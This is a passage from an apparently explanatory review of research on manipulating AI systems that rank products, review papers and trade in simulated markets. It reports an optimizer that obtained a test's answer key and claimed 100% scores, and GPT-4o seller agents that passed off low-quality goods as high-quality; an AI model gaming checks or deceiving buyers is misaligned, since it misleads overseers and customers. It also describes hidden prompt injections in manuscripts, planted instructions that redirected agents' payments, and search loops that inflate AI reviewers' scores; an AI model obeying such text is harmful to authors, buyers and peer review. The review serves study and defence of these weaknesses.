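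On average, the single rewrite raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But market share rose by 9 to 24 points in six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, and did not change significantly in the other 18.

One of the six was a desk pad in the mousepad category. The old title began with "Leather Desk Pad Protector" and mentioned near the end that the pad was waterproof. The new one put "Large PU Leather Desk Pad" and "Non-Slip Waterproof" first. With GPT-4.1 as the buyer, the pad's share rose by 21.8 points, while Amazon Basics and other brands lost share. With Claude Sonnet 4 it rose by 5.3 points, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash by 2.0, which was not significant.

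The seller's assistant made only one attempt, but a real seller could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of a large gain, a few attempts would usually be enough to get one. The attempts may not be independent, though, if some products have little room for improvement.

### Rules of thumb and automatic search

*Generative engine optimization* is the practice of rewriting web or product text so that AI systems cite or recommend it more. It is named after search engine optimization, which does the same for Google rankings. Consultants offer plenty of advice on it, and Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested that advice in *E-GEO*.

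Researchers collected 13,746 shopping requests, based on posts in a Reddit forum about durable products, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. Five language models acted as the shopping engine and ranked the ten listings. For each of 2,000 test requests, the researchers picked one listing at random, had another model rewrite it, and counted how many places it moved in the ranking. They didn't give the rewriting model the requests, because a seller doesn't know what customers will ask.

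Fifteen rewriting instructions represented the rules of thumb, such as adopting an authoritative tone or adding a list of questions and answers. When GPT-4.1 applied them, most moved listings down the ranking. An authoritative tone lowered a listing by 0.6 places on average, and an advertising style by 1.8. Only four instructions did better than a plain one-sentence request to make the description rank higher. The best of these, which asked for text formatted like a language model's own output, raised a listing by 0.14 places.

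The researchers then automated the search. A program tried an instruction on 100 requests and recorded how the rewritten listings fared with GPT-4.1 and three of the five ranking models. GPT-4.1 then used the results to revise the instruction for the next batch. After 20 batches, the program kept the version that did best on separate requests. The program ran this search once from each of the fifteen rules, and the best final instruction gained 0.29 places, about twice as much as the best rule of thumb. The revised instructions also tended to do better with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not used in the search.

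The fifteen searches produced similar final instructions, even the one that began by turning every listing into a short story. These instructions typically asked for accurate text that was easy to scan and full of words that customers might use. Because the searches started so differently, the similarity probably means that the ranking models all tend to rank that style higher. But GPT-4.1 made all the revisions, so its own tendencies may explain some of the similarity.

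Using a stronger model for the rewriting helped more than improving the instruction. Given the plain one-sentence request, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each raised rankings by nearly 0.6 places on average, twice the best result of the automatic search with GPT-4.1. A seller who knows nothing about generative engine optimization can therefore get much of the benefit by asking a strong chatbot for a rewrite.

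How much does it help to see the ranking? Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods on the same 729 items, most of them products, in lists of seven to ten. They measured the gain as a share of the longest possible climb, so that 1 means moving from last place to first. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the ranker, the results fell into four groups:

- Strings of characters that a program had optimized using the ranker's own weights, but without knowing the shop's exact ranking instructions, gained 0.01 to 0.03.
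- A persuasive addition that another model wrote in one attempt gained 0.05.
- The six best styles of rewriting, again written in one attempt and without access to the ranker, gained 0.08 to 0.13.
- A search that tried out additions on the ranker, kept the best and varied them gained 0.18.

The search brought 24% of products into first place, using an average of 74 responses from the ranker per product, while the single attempt brought 7% into first place. Both used the same model to write the additions, so feedback made most of the difference.

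The methods ranked similarly on three other language models, but the size of the gains differed. GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, and no method gained more than 0.10 on it. Measured gains also depend heavily on the test. When Nimase and colleagues rescored a set of texts from an earlier study with their own procedure, the average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The shop's layout, the wording of the request and the order of the listings can matter more than the trick, so gains from different studies are hard to compare.

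### When does optimization become exploitation?

None of these rewrites changed the products. They aren't necessarily exploits, because a clearer listing can help an assistant find the right product for a customer who would otherwise have missed it. The rewrites should be judged by whether buyers end up with better products. An improvement makes an assistant's judgement more accurate, so good products with poor listings rise and overrated ones fall, whereas an exploit raises one seller's product regardless of its quality.

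Bagga and colleagues believe their gains are mostly improvements. Their ranking instructions asked the model to mark down misleading or manipulative descriptions and list the products it found questionable. They then tried fourteen manipulative styles, including fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands. Styles that the models flagged more often generally lost more places in the ranking.

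Bagga and colleagues also ran the automatic search with the goal of ranking high without being caught. At first, the models flagged every listing rewritten under an instruction to use extreme superlatives. The search turned that instruction into a request for neutral, factual prose, and by the end the models flagged fewer than 8% of its listings. With GPT-5 as the ranker, the instruction's average effect went from a loss of 4.1 places to a gain of 0.5. They conclude that, with the clause in place, the gains come from better content, not manipulation.

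The evidence supports only part of this. The clause did make crude manipulation a losing strategy, at least for these models. But the search rewarded text that the ranking models favored and did not flag, so it would end with unflagged text whether or not that text helped buyers. A seller of a bad product can also adopt a neutral tone.

A separate filter for manipulative text doesn't solve the problem either. Nimase and colleagues had another language model judge whether a description was meant to influence a ranking. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the original texts, it flagged only 10% of the rewrites in an authoritative style and 31% of those that combined all the styles. Both kinds of rewrite kept most of their gain.

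Another reason for doubt is that Bagga and colleagues picked one product in ten at random, so on average it suited the customer no better than the other nine. If rewriting only corrected the ranking models' mistakes, some of these products would rise and others would fall, and the average change in rank would be close to zero. The average could still rise if the models mark products down for missing details, but the nine rivals' listings were, on average, just as incomplete and would deserve the same help.

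Any harm in this experiment was probably small. In a check of 100 requests, about nine of the ten products were relevant on average, so a slightly different order would matter little to the customer. Bagga and colleagues say that a higher rank doesn't show that users are better off.

The mousepad in ACES is a harder case for their reading. Its new title was accurate, judging by the seller's features, so a clause against misleading text probably wouldn't have caught it. Yet the title gained ten times as many points with GPT-4.1 as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If it had only told buyers something useful, its effect on the two models should have been more similar. ACES can't show that customers did worse, because a request for a good mousepad has no correct answer. It does show that a truthful rewrite can produce a large gain that depends mostly on the model.

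Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) ran a cleaner test in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They gave AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the two descriptions. They then raised that product's price in steps until the models chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point shows how much more the customer would pay because of the sentence.

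Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of sentence won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal. When Buecheler and colleagues raised the price, the premium the models would accept ranged from 1.6% for the weakest kind to 21.4% for the strongest. A sentence about popularity may contain real information, and the researchers don't treat every premium as a bias. But one of the largest premiums came from stating that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, when the rival's description stated that 1 in 10 returns it. Although the sentence is true, this is exploitation by the criterion above, because the two products have the same return rate and the customer pays more for nothing.

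Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, looked at products that customers should not buy. They wrote 600 requests in six categories, such as baby monitors and office chairs, and collected real candidates and web sources for each with ChatGPT's shopping feature. GPT-5.5 then split each request into strict requirements and softer preferences, which the models under test did not see. These determined a score for every product:

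U = α × (share of strict requirements met) + (1 − α) × (fit with preferences) − penalties

α sets the balance between the two kinds of need, and the penalties cover problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns. For each request, the researchers chose three products that were not the best answer. They rewrote one seller's page at a time, in 22 ways, and left all other sources truthful. As a control, they wrote a version in the same format that kept the product's decisive flaw.

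The truthful version of the page hardly helped the flawed products. With Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, they appeared in the top three recommendations 3.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the original page. The misleading versions that most resembled real web pages raised this to 80% on average. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, the rate rose from 4.6% to 73%. The largest rise for any model was 83.2 percentage points.

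With Gemma 4, the share of top recommendations that broke one of the customer's strict requirements also rose, from 17% to 76%. But a best-matching product still appeared in Gemma's top three almost as often as before (68%, down from 71%), so a customer who compared all three could find it.

The strongest version for two of the three main models was a comparison note that left out the product's flaw and used the language of evidence. Omission is hard to detect from the page alone because every remaining sentence can be accurate. Three volunteers rated how faithful Bagga and colleagues' rewrites were to the original listings, giving an average of 91 out of 100, but a rewrite can be faithful to a listing that never mentioned the flaw.

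A defence like Bagga and colleagues' clause was not enough here. When Wen and colleagues told the models to require clear support for important claims, flawed products still appeared in Gemma's top three 65% of the time, down from 80%. Having the models ignore instructions on the page aimed at AI systems made almost no difference, because most of the harm came from misleading evidence. The best defence made the model list the supporting and conflicting evidence for each claim before ranking the products. That cut the rate to 50% with Gemma 4 and 39% with Qwen3.6, still far above the 3% and 8% for truthful pages.

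These experiments show how vulnerable the models are, not how often sellers exploit them. Wen and colleagues mainly tested fairly small models, and stronger ones may resist manipulation better. In the *E-GEO* tests, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged manipulative listings more readily than the other three models.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and could check directly whether the buyer got what it needed. They took ten real data-collection tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, all from the same online store, and ran each on 30 products or accounts to learn which could answer each of 360 questions per platform. AI systems then rewrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds, solely to get the tools chosen more often. The buyers were two coding assistants, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that saw only the descriptions. Prices were equal, which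 ruled out bargaining.

With the vendors' original descriptions, the tool the buyers picked could answer the Amazon question 89% of the time. Perfect choices would have reached 98%, so better descriptions could have helped somewhat. With four of the five seller models, the descriptions claimed more and more and the best tool often lost customers to other capable ones, but the buyers' success stayed about the same.

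With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, success on the Amazon questions fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. These sellers claimed data that their tools didn't return and copied each other's wording until the descriptions were nearly the same. The buyers then chose largely by position in the list, which the researchers shuffled for every question.

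## What have authors found in AI systems that grade and review?

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI systems in their papers. The text was white on white or too small to notice, but a language model that received the file could read it. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, two combined these requests, and three supplied an outline of the whole review, with strengths to stress and trivial faults to mention.

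Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each paper before accepting it, and many reviewers now let a chatbot do some or all of the work. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software classed 21% of 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. Some authors have hidden text in their papers that asks AI reviewers for favourable treatment. One author defended this as a test for reviewers who misuse AI. Lin replies that a test would only need to make an AI-written review recognizable, whereas these requests all favoured the author. Many had almost the same wording, so the authors probably copied them from one another. The true number of such papers is unknown, because authors can delete the text before they post a paper publicly.

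Instructions inserted into a paper often change the scores that AI reviewers give it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten language models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, with and without an added line that praised the paper and asked for high scores. With GPT-5-mini, the line raised the share of papers that received an accepting score from 54% to 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little room to rise, because it accepted 94% without the line, compared with 43% for human reviewers. A simple test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) had the same limitation, since the model already rated the paper very highly. When Keuper instead added a line that called the paper bad, five of the ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted none of the papers.

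A reviewing model should take instructions from the person using it and treat the paper as material to judge. Both arrive as text, though, and the model has presumably learned to treat text that looks like an instruction as a real request. Three of the models in Keuper's test hardly reacted to the instruction added to the paper, and the same three often gave scores that don't exist on the review form. Keuper suggests that models may become easier to manipulate as they get better at following instructions.

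### Conferences ban hidden text, then use it

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared in July 2025 that hiding a request for a favourable review in a paper is scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with AI. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares authors who do this to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organizers found a handful of cases among papers they had already accepted, and let these stand because the conference was about a week away. For 2026 they announced that they would reject such papers without review. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) quotes an author whose submission to another major conference was rejected in this way.

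ICML 2026 also used hidden text, to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file to include both in the review. Any given pair comes up less than once in ten billion draws, so a review that contained both had almost certainly passed through a language model. A person then checked every case. The organizers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of them.

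The method catches only careless reviewers, because anyone who finds the instruction can remove it. But in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time. Later in 2026, NeurIPS, another large AI conference, used a similar method. Sören Auer, one of its reviewers, told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026) that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text.

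### A search that leaves the evidence alone

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, studied how far authors could raise an AI reviewer's score with ordinary, visible writing. Peer review suits this question better than shopping does, because a paper contains the evidence for its claims. The score is meant to measure how sound the science is, which shouldn't change if the experiments and results stay the same. A higher score must then come from something else.

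The researchers divided each paper into three zones. A program could rewrite the abstract, introduction, discussion, conclusion and comparison with earlier research, provided that it added no claim the original didn't support. It could rephrase the description of the methods and the analysis of the results, but had to keep the facts. It could not touch the data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. Within these limits it carried out a search that they call *adversarial repackaging*:

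1. An AI reviewer with a conference's official guidelines reviews the original paper three times.
2. A language model reads the reviews and lists the recurring complaints and the strengths that the reviewer has recognized.
3. It picks kinds of edit from a pool of more than 20 to answer the most serious complaints. It avoids those that backfired earlier and protects the recognized strengths.
4. It edits the paper, and the AI reviewer reviews the new version three times.
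5. Another model compares the new reviews with the original ones. It scores the change in praise and the change in the severity of criticism, each from −10 to +10.
6. The program either keeps the new version or goes back to the best one so far, and then starts another round, up to a total of eight.

To keep a revision, the program requires that praise has risen by more than 1 point, that criticism has not worsened by 1 point or more, and that the rise in praise minus the change in criticism is above 0.8. It then computes

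selection score = 0.8 × average rating + 0.2 × (change in praise − change in criticism)

and keeps the revision only if this beats the best version so far. An original with a rating of 4 would score 3.2. If a revision also gets a 4, but with praise up by 2 and criticism unchanged, it scores 3.6 and replaces the original. The search therefore selects for warmer reviews as well as higher ratings.

Yang and colleagues ran it on more than 500 unpublished papers with middling scores on ICLR's scale from 1 to 10. Average ratings rose from 3.80 to 5.27 with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, from 4.18 to 5.42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 5.12 to 6.03 with GPT-5-mini. The mean gain was 1.21 points, and 75.1% of attempts raised the rating by at least one point. A 5 is just below the line for acceptance and a 6 is just above it, so the typical paper moved from a clear rejection to a borderline case.

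Luck explains little of this increase. Repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points. If the edits had done nothing, picking the best of eight versions, each reviewed three times, would have added only about 0.2 points. Before the search, the ratings were also a reasonable guide to human ratings. On 64 papers from earlier ICLR conferences, they correlated at about 0.6 with the average human rating, although the models may have seen some of those papers in training.

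It was easier to increase the reviewers' praise than to reduce their criticism. Praise grew in 86.1% of rounds and shrank in 12.4%, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in the other 31.6%. In nearly a fifth of rounds, the reviewer became both more enthusiastic and more critical, and sometimes the rating still went up. Edits that changed how a paper presented its place in the field survived selection in 49% of the rounds that used them, and edits that discussed existing results at greater length survived in 45%, compared with 28% for edits that polished the prose.

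One paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after a program rewrote it. The paper tested a new measure on only two datasets, which the AI reviewer had called too few for a top conference. The revision described the same datasets as "complementary data regimes", and the reviewer then repeated that phrase among the paper's strengths and softened its complaint. Two other complaints disappeared and a third turned into praise. The reviewer also made two new criticisms, both about limitations that the program had mentioned in the revision.

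When a paper's weakness was a concrete gap in its experiments, its ratings levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 no matter how much the program rewrote it.

The revisions may have changed the science, which the design was meant to hold fixed. Three people compared 30 pairs of versions without knowing which was the original, and by their combined scores only 20 had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 (different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93 but the main claims only 0.97. Yang and colleagues read this as confirmation that only the narrative changed, but a paper's claims are part of its science. If the revisions claimed more on the same evidence, a good reviewer should have marked them down.

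### Why other experiments found smaller gains

Baumann and colleagues tried a much simpler method, which they call *paper laundering*. They gave a language model a paper's source file and one AI review and had it rewrite the paper once, for about $0.25. They tested this on 60 papers from ICLR 2026 under 24 conditions, combining four instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10, with a clear rise in nearly every condition. The rewrites added both hedging words and emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so laundering could make a paper worse.

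*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports the weakest effects. The researchers took 984 papers submitted to a review system for language research and had Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small open-weight model, review and edit each one for ten rounds. When the instructions allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of the papers ended with a higher score, 42% with the same one and 22% with a lower one. When the researchers rescored the unedited papers as a control, 27% went up and 28% went down. The edits therefore had a real but small effect, and much of the movement was noise. Looser instructions did not help, even when they allowed the model to invent evidence, in which case 36% of papers rose and 28% fell. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model mostly declined to fabricate results, or that its changes made the papers inconsistent.

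Much of the difference probably comes from how extensive each search was. Yang and colleagues reproduced the single rewrite with their own reviewers and gained 0.33 points with Claude Sonnet 4, close to the result for laundering. Eight rounds with a fixed set of edits and no rule for discarding failures gained 0.90, and the full search gained 1.53 on the same papers. The loop in *Review Arcade* had more rounds, but it kept each edit whether or not the score had risen, so harmful edits could stay. It also used only one review per version, which makes it hard to tell a good edit from a lucky score.

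The choice of model also matters. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used newer models in the most systematic test so far, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* They took 120 ICLR 2026 papers, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite each paper, changing one of six features at a time in each of two opposite directions. Five AI models then reviewed the rewritten papers.

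Stressing the reported evidence raised the rating by 0.29 points on average, and playing it down lowered it by 0.30. For claims of novelty, the bolder version gained 0.19 and the more cautious version lost 0.35. At least with these reviewers, describing a result modestly lowered the rating more than boasting raised it. Fancier or simpler vocabulary made almost no difference.

When Li and colleagues shifted all six features in the favourable direction at once, ratings rose substantially when Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Showing the rewriter a review first was not reliably better than a second pass without one, and gains shrank after the second pass. Some reviewing models rated the rewritten papers lower than the originals. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive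 to the wording. Li and colleagues conclude that rhetoric is not a universal way to fool AI reviewers.

| | Edits | Rounds | Discards failed edits? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | All presentation, evidence fixed | Up to 8 | Yes | +1.21 out of 10 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Whole paper, no new experiments | 1 | No | +0.45 out of 10 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic only | 10 | No | 36% up, 22% down |
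| Li and colleagues | One feature at a time | 1 | No | At most +0.29 |

Starting scores also affect the comparison. Li and colleagues found that papers with low AI scores tended to score higher after rewriting, and papers with high scores tended to score lower, perhaps partly because an unusually low first score is often bad luck. Yang and colleagues left out papers that already scored well, so their gain of 1.21 is a fair estimate for middling papers under a determined search but too high for papers in general.

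Authors can raise a paper's score without knowing which model will review it. Yang and colleagues tested each reviewing model on papers they had optimized against a different one. Scores rose by an average of 0.88 points, compared with 1.42 when the models matched. The gain varied by pair of models. Papers optimized against Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 1.93 points with Claude Sonnet 4, but those optimized against GPT-5-mini gained 0.13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

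### Exploits that break a rule and exploits that don't

A conference can filter out hidden instructions because no honest author needs text that readers can't see. Lin recommends comparing the text stored in a file with the text that a program reads from an image of the page. Some systems are protected by accident. In Keuper's tests, the Gemini website missed invisible text that ChatGPT picked up, apparently because Gemini worked from images of the pages. Authors may find ways around such checks, but organizers at least know what to look for.

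Repackaged papers contain no similar sign that a filter could look for. Authors are supposed to explain how their work relates to earlier research, list their contributions and discuss their limitations, and no conference forbids them to do it well. The same new paragraph may clear up a real misunderstanding or make a weak result look strong. Yang and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the description matches the science, which nobody can tell from the wording alone. A filter would have to judge the research correctly to detect the exploit, and an AI reviewer that could do that wouldn't need the filter.

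As with product listings, some of these edits are improvements. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 sources, describes a system called APRES that revises only a paper's presentation. Experts often preferred the revised versions.

The score should also fall when the science gets worse, and the evidence against AI reviewers is stronger on this point. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which Dycke and Gurevych made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. The change broke the link between a claim and its support in 391 of them and was harmless in the other 540. The automated reviewers' scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. Together with the gains from rewriting, this suggests that presentation affects these scores more easily than soundness does, as one would expect of a learned proxy.

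### Are human reviewers any better?

People who favour AI review reasonably reply that human reviewers also like confident writing and agree little with each other. Different people's scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.26 in the papers Hatzel and colleagues studied, and at 0.14 in a sample of ICLR papers. In 2021 NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees, and one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. AI reviewers agree with each other much more, with a correlation of 0.49 in simulations by Baumann and colleagues.

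Baumann and colleagues answer that it matters whether reviewers make the same mistakes. One person may be too easily impressed by formal proofs and another by large tables, and averaging several people's judgments partly cancels these biases. Models trained on similar data tend to share biases, so averaging doesn't remove them. An author who finds one can exploit it with all the reviewers at once. The transfer of exploits between models supports this, at least for models from the same developer.

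It is also much harder to search for inputs that exploit human reviewers. An author gets a few human reviews after weeks or months, and usually from different people the next time. An AI reviewer will assess as many versions of a paper as the author likes, one after another. So even if people and AI systems favored good presentation equally, the author could tune a paper much more closely to the AI.

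This argument is plausible but lacks a direct test. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which human reviewers judge both the original and the edited versions. The people who checked the repackaged papers compared only their content and did not rate them. If human reviewers also rated the edited versions higher by a similar amount, the experiments would have shown a weakness of peer review in general.

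For now, few conferences give an AI reviewer much authority, and Wang and colleagues found little evidence that manipulation has changed official decisions. At the AAAI conference in 2026, all 22,977 papers in full review received an AI review, but these reviews gave no scores or recommendations. The more immediate route for manipulation is through human reviewers who use AI on their own. These reviewers were slightly more lenient on average even before authors had learned to write for them. In one analysis that the survey cites, ICLR 2024 papers with an AI-assisted review had an acceptance rate 3.1 percentage points higher than comparable papers without one, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers.

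## What changes when the searcher is another AI system?

AI already did much of the search described so far. In the *E-GEO* tests GPT-4.1 revised its own instructions batch after batch, and a language model rewrote the papers that AI reviewers then scored higher. In both cases a person set the goal and a model made the attempts. Unlike a human copywriter, a model doesn't tire, and each attempt costs very little. If it is the same model as its target, or a close relative, it may also share the target's tendencies. And since many buyers rely on a few models, an exploit that works on one may work across much of the market.

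### Cheap attempts without fatigue

Writing 1,000 versions of a product listing by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about four weeks of full-time work. Baumann and colleagues paid about $0.25 to have a model rewrite an entire scientific paper, so having a model write 1,000 versions of a listing should cost well under $250. But the gain from a search grows slowly with the number of tries, so cheap attempts add little to a listing that somebody would have worked hard on anyway. They matter more for listings that nobody would have thought worth the effort, because a shop with 10,000 products can now run a search for every one.

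No one seems to have tested whether fatigue matters apart from cost. A test would have to give people and programs the same number of attempts and compare their later attempts, but the experiments on listings and papers compared programs with other programs.

The behavior of programs left running by their owners is better documented. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that kept rewriting another AI system's instructions to raise the score from an AI judge. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms, and the optimizer ended up opening every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The score rose, but the explanations got no better. Other runs obtained the answer key and reported 100% on all six sets of tests, where clean runs scored between 35% and 89%.

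### A shared taste for AI-written text

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour things that a language model has described. Five models wrote descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films that already had descriptions written by people. The same models then chose between the human and the AI version of each item, in both orders. On average they chose the AI version more often than human judges did. The gap was largest for products described by GPT-4. The models chose those descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people chose them 36% of the time.

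Both descriptions in a pair were of the same product, so a better description was not evidence of a better product. The models were also asked which product to choose, not which text they liked. The result for papers is less clear. In Laurito and colleagues' 2024 preprint, *AI-AI Bias*, people also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time, so the abstracts may simply have been good. The human judges were a small group of research assistants, and all the models are now old.

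*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Žatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to test whether a model has a special advantage when it writes for a copy of itself, and found no clear one. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The design had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one, but that would be far smaller than the gap of 41 to 59 points between models and people on GPT-4's product text.

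Hiring may be different. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen résumés. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, these models may favour résumés written by the same model over those written by people or by competing models. Žatuchin found a similar advantage of 14.8 points in an earlier experiment on models that answer questions from supplied texts. But the model's own texts mostly repeated what it already believed, so it is hard to tell whether the advantage came from familiar style or from agreement. The evidence on same-model knowledge is mixed so far, and the effect probably depends on the task.

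Work by Wataoka and colleagues, which Žatuchin cites, suggests one explanation for the shared preference. AI judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Models trained on similar data will find much the same text predictable. If so, an AI seller needs no special knowledge of the buyer, because its ordinary writing already suits most AI buyers. This would fit the *E-GEO* result that a plain request to a strong chatbot beat every rule of thumb.

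A general style thus carries over between models better than finely tuned edits do. Papers that Yang and colleagues optimized against one AI reviewer kept about 60% of their gain with another, and the reworded desk pad did far better with GPT-4.1 than with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Markets with AI on both sides

Laurito's models each made a single choice between two texts. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI agents search, negotiate and pay. Each customer's assistant agent looks for businesses, messages them and accepts an offer, while each business's service agent answers questions and makes offers. The larger of the two markets has 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

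The measure of success is the customer's utility,

U = V × F − P

where P is the price paid and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V is what the customer's need is worth, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. Suppose somebody wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a place with outdoor seating. Then V is $22. Paying $10 at a suitable restaurant gives a utility of $12, and paying $10 at one without outdoor seating gives −$10. Consumer welfare is the sum over all purchases.

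Assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare when they received the three best-matching businesses for each request, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Going from 3 search results to 100 lowered welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses put fake awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, or planted instructions to AI customers in their descriptions. The planted instructions came in a mild and an aggressive version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost completely unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although the aggressive instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Planted instructions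 often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and popularity also worked on the two small models.

Every model had a strong bias toward the first offer it received. The abstract reports that responding first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, but the detailed results vary more than that. Models took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the most biased models and in some conditions always took the first offer. So although no lie swayed it, a seller could still exploit it by answering faster, and a filter would not flag a fast answer.

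Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a slower business has a better one. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is partly why long lists lowered welfare. The businesses in their market didn't learn from experience, so the experiment doesn't show AI sellers discovering the bias. But any seller who compared sales with response times would find it quickly.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds, and the sellers remembered earlier rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. Sellers could advertise either kind as high quality, and buyers learned the actual quality only after paying. Buyers then rated the sellers, and the ratings became public after a delay.

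Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but on average they sold low-quality products as high-quality in 45.8 of 357 sales, about 13%. In a second version of the market, a seller could stake $8 on a claim, and a cheated buyer could pay a $1 fee to collect the stake. Deceptive sales fell to 14 of 462, and both buyers and sellers earned more.

These counts were measured in only five runs of each market, and the incentive to cheat was an assumption of the simulation. A cheating sale earned $6 and an honest one at most $4, and the sellers' instructions stated that they could advertise any quality they liked and included the profit from doing so. Buyers also had so much money that every listed product sold, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's profit. GPT-4o was surprisingly honest compared with a seller who cared only about profit, who would have made nine low-quality products each round, advertised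 them all as high-quality and earned $54, against $16 for four honest high-quality ones.

Lei and colleagues also report the share of sellers who intended to exploit each weakness of the reputation system, which was 100% for switching to low quality in the last round. These figures are much weaker evidence than the sales because they come from questions with two possible answers, one of which described the exploit.

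The platform can search for exploits too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates six sellers whose products differ in quality and a platform that ranks them. The sellers decide how aggressively to tune their descriptions and how much to bid for a good rank. The platform decides how much weight to give bids relative to quality, and it hands out badges. Over 20,000 rounds, the sellers and the platform each learn by trial and error which choices pay best, without communicating.

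When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumer surplus, which is the quality of the chosen product minus its price, was 37.1% lower than in a market with honest sellers and a ranking by quality. When only the platform learned, the loss was 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, consumers gained 9.6%, because better products earned higher profits and their makers could afford more promotion. Adding these two effects would give a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned. Affonso calls this *tacit collusion*, since the two sides cooperate against the customer without any agreement.

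No AI model bought anything in this simulation. The buyer is a formula that scores each product as

0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bias

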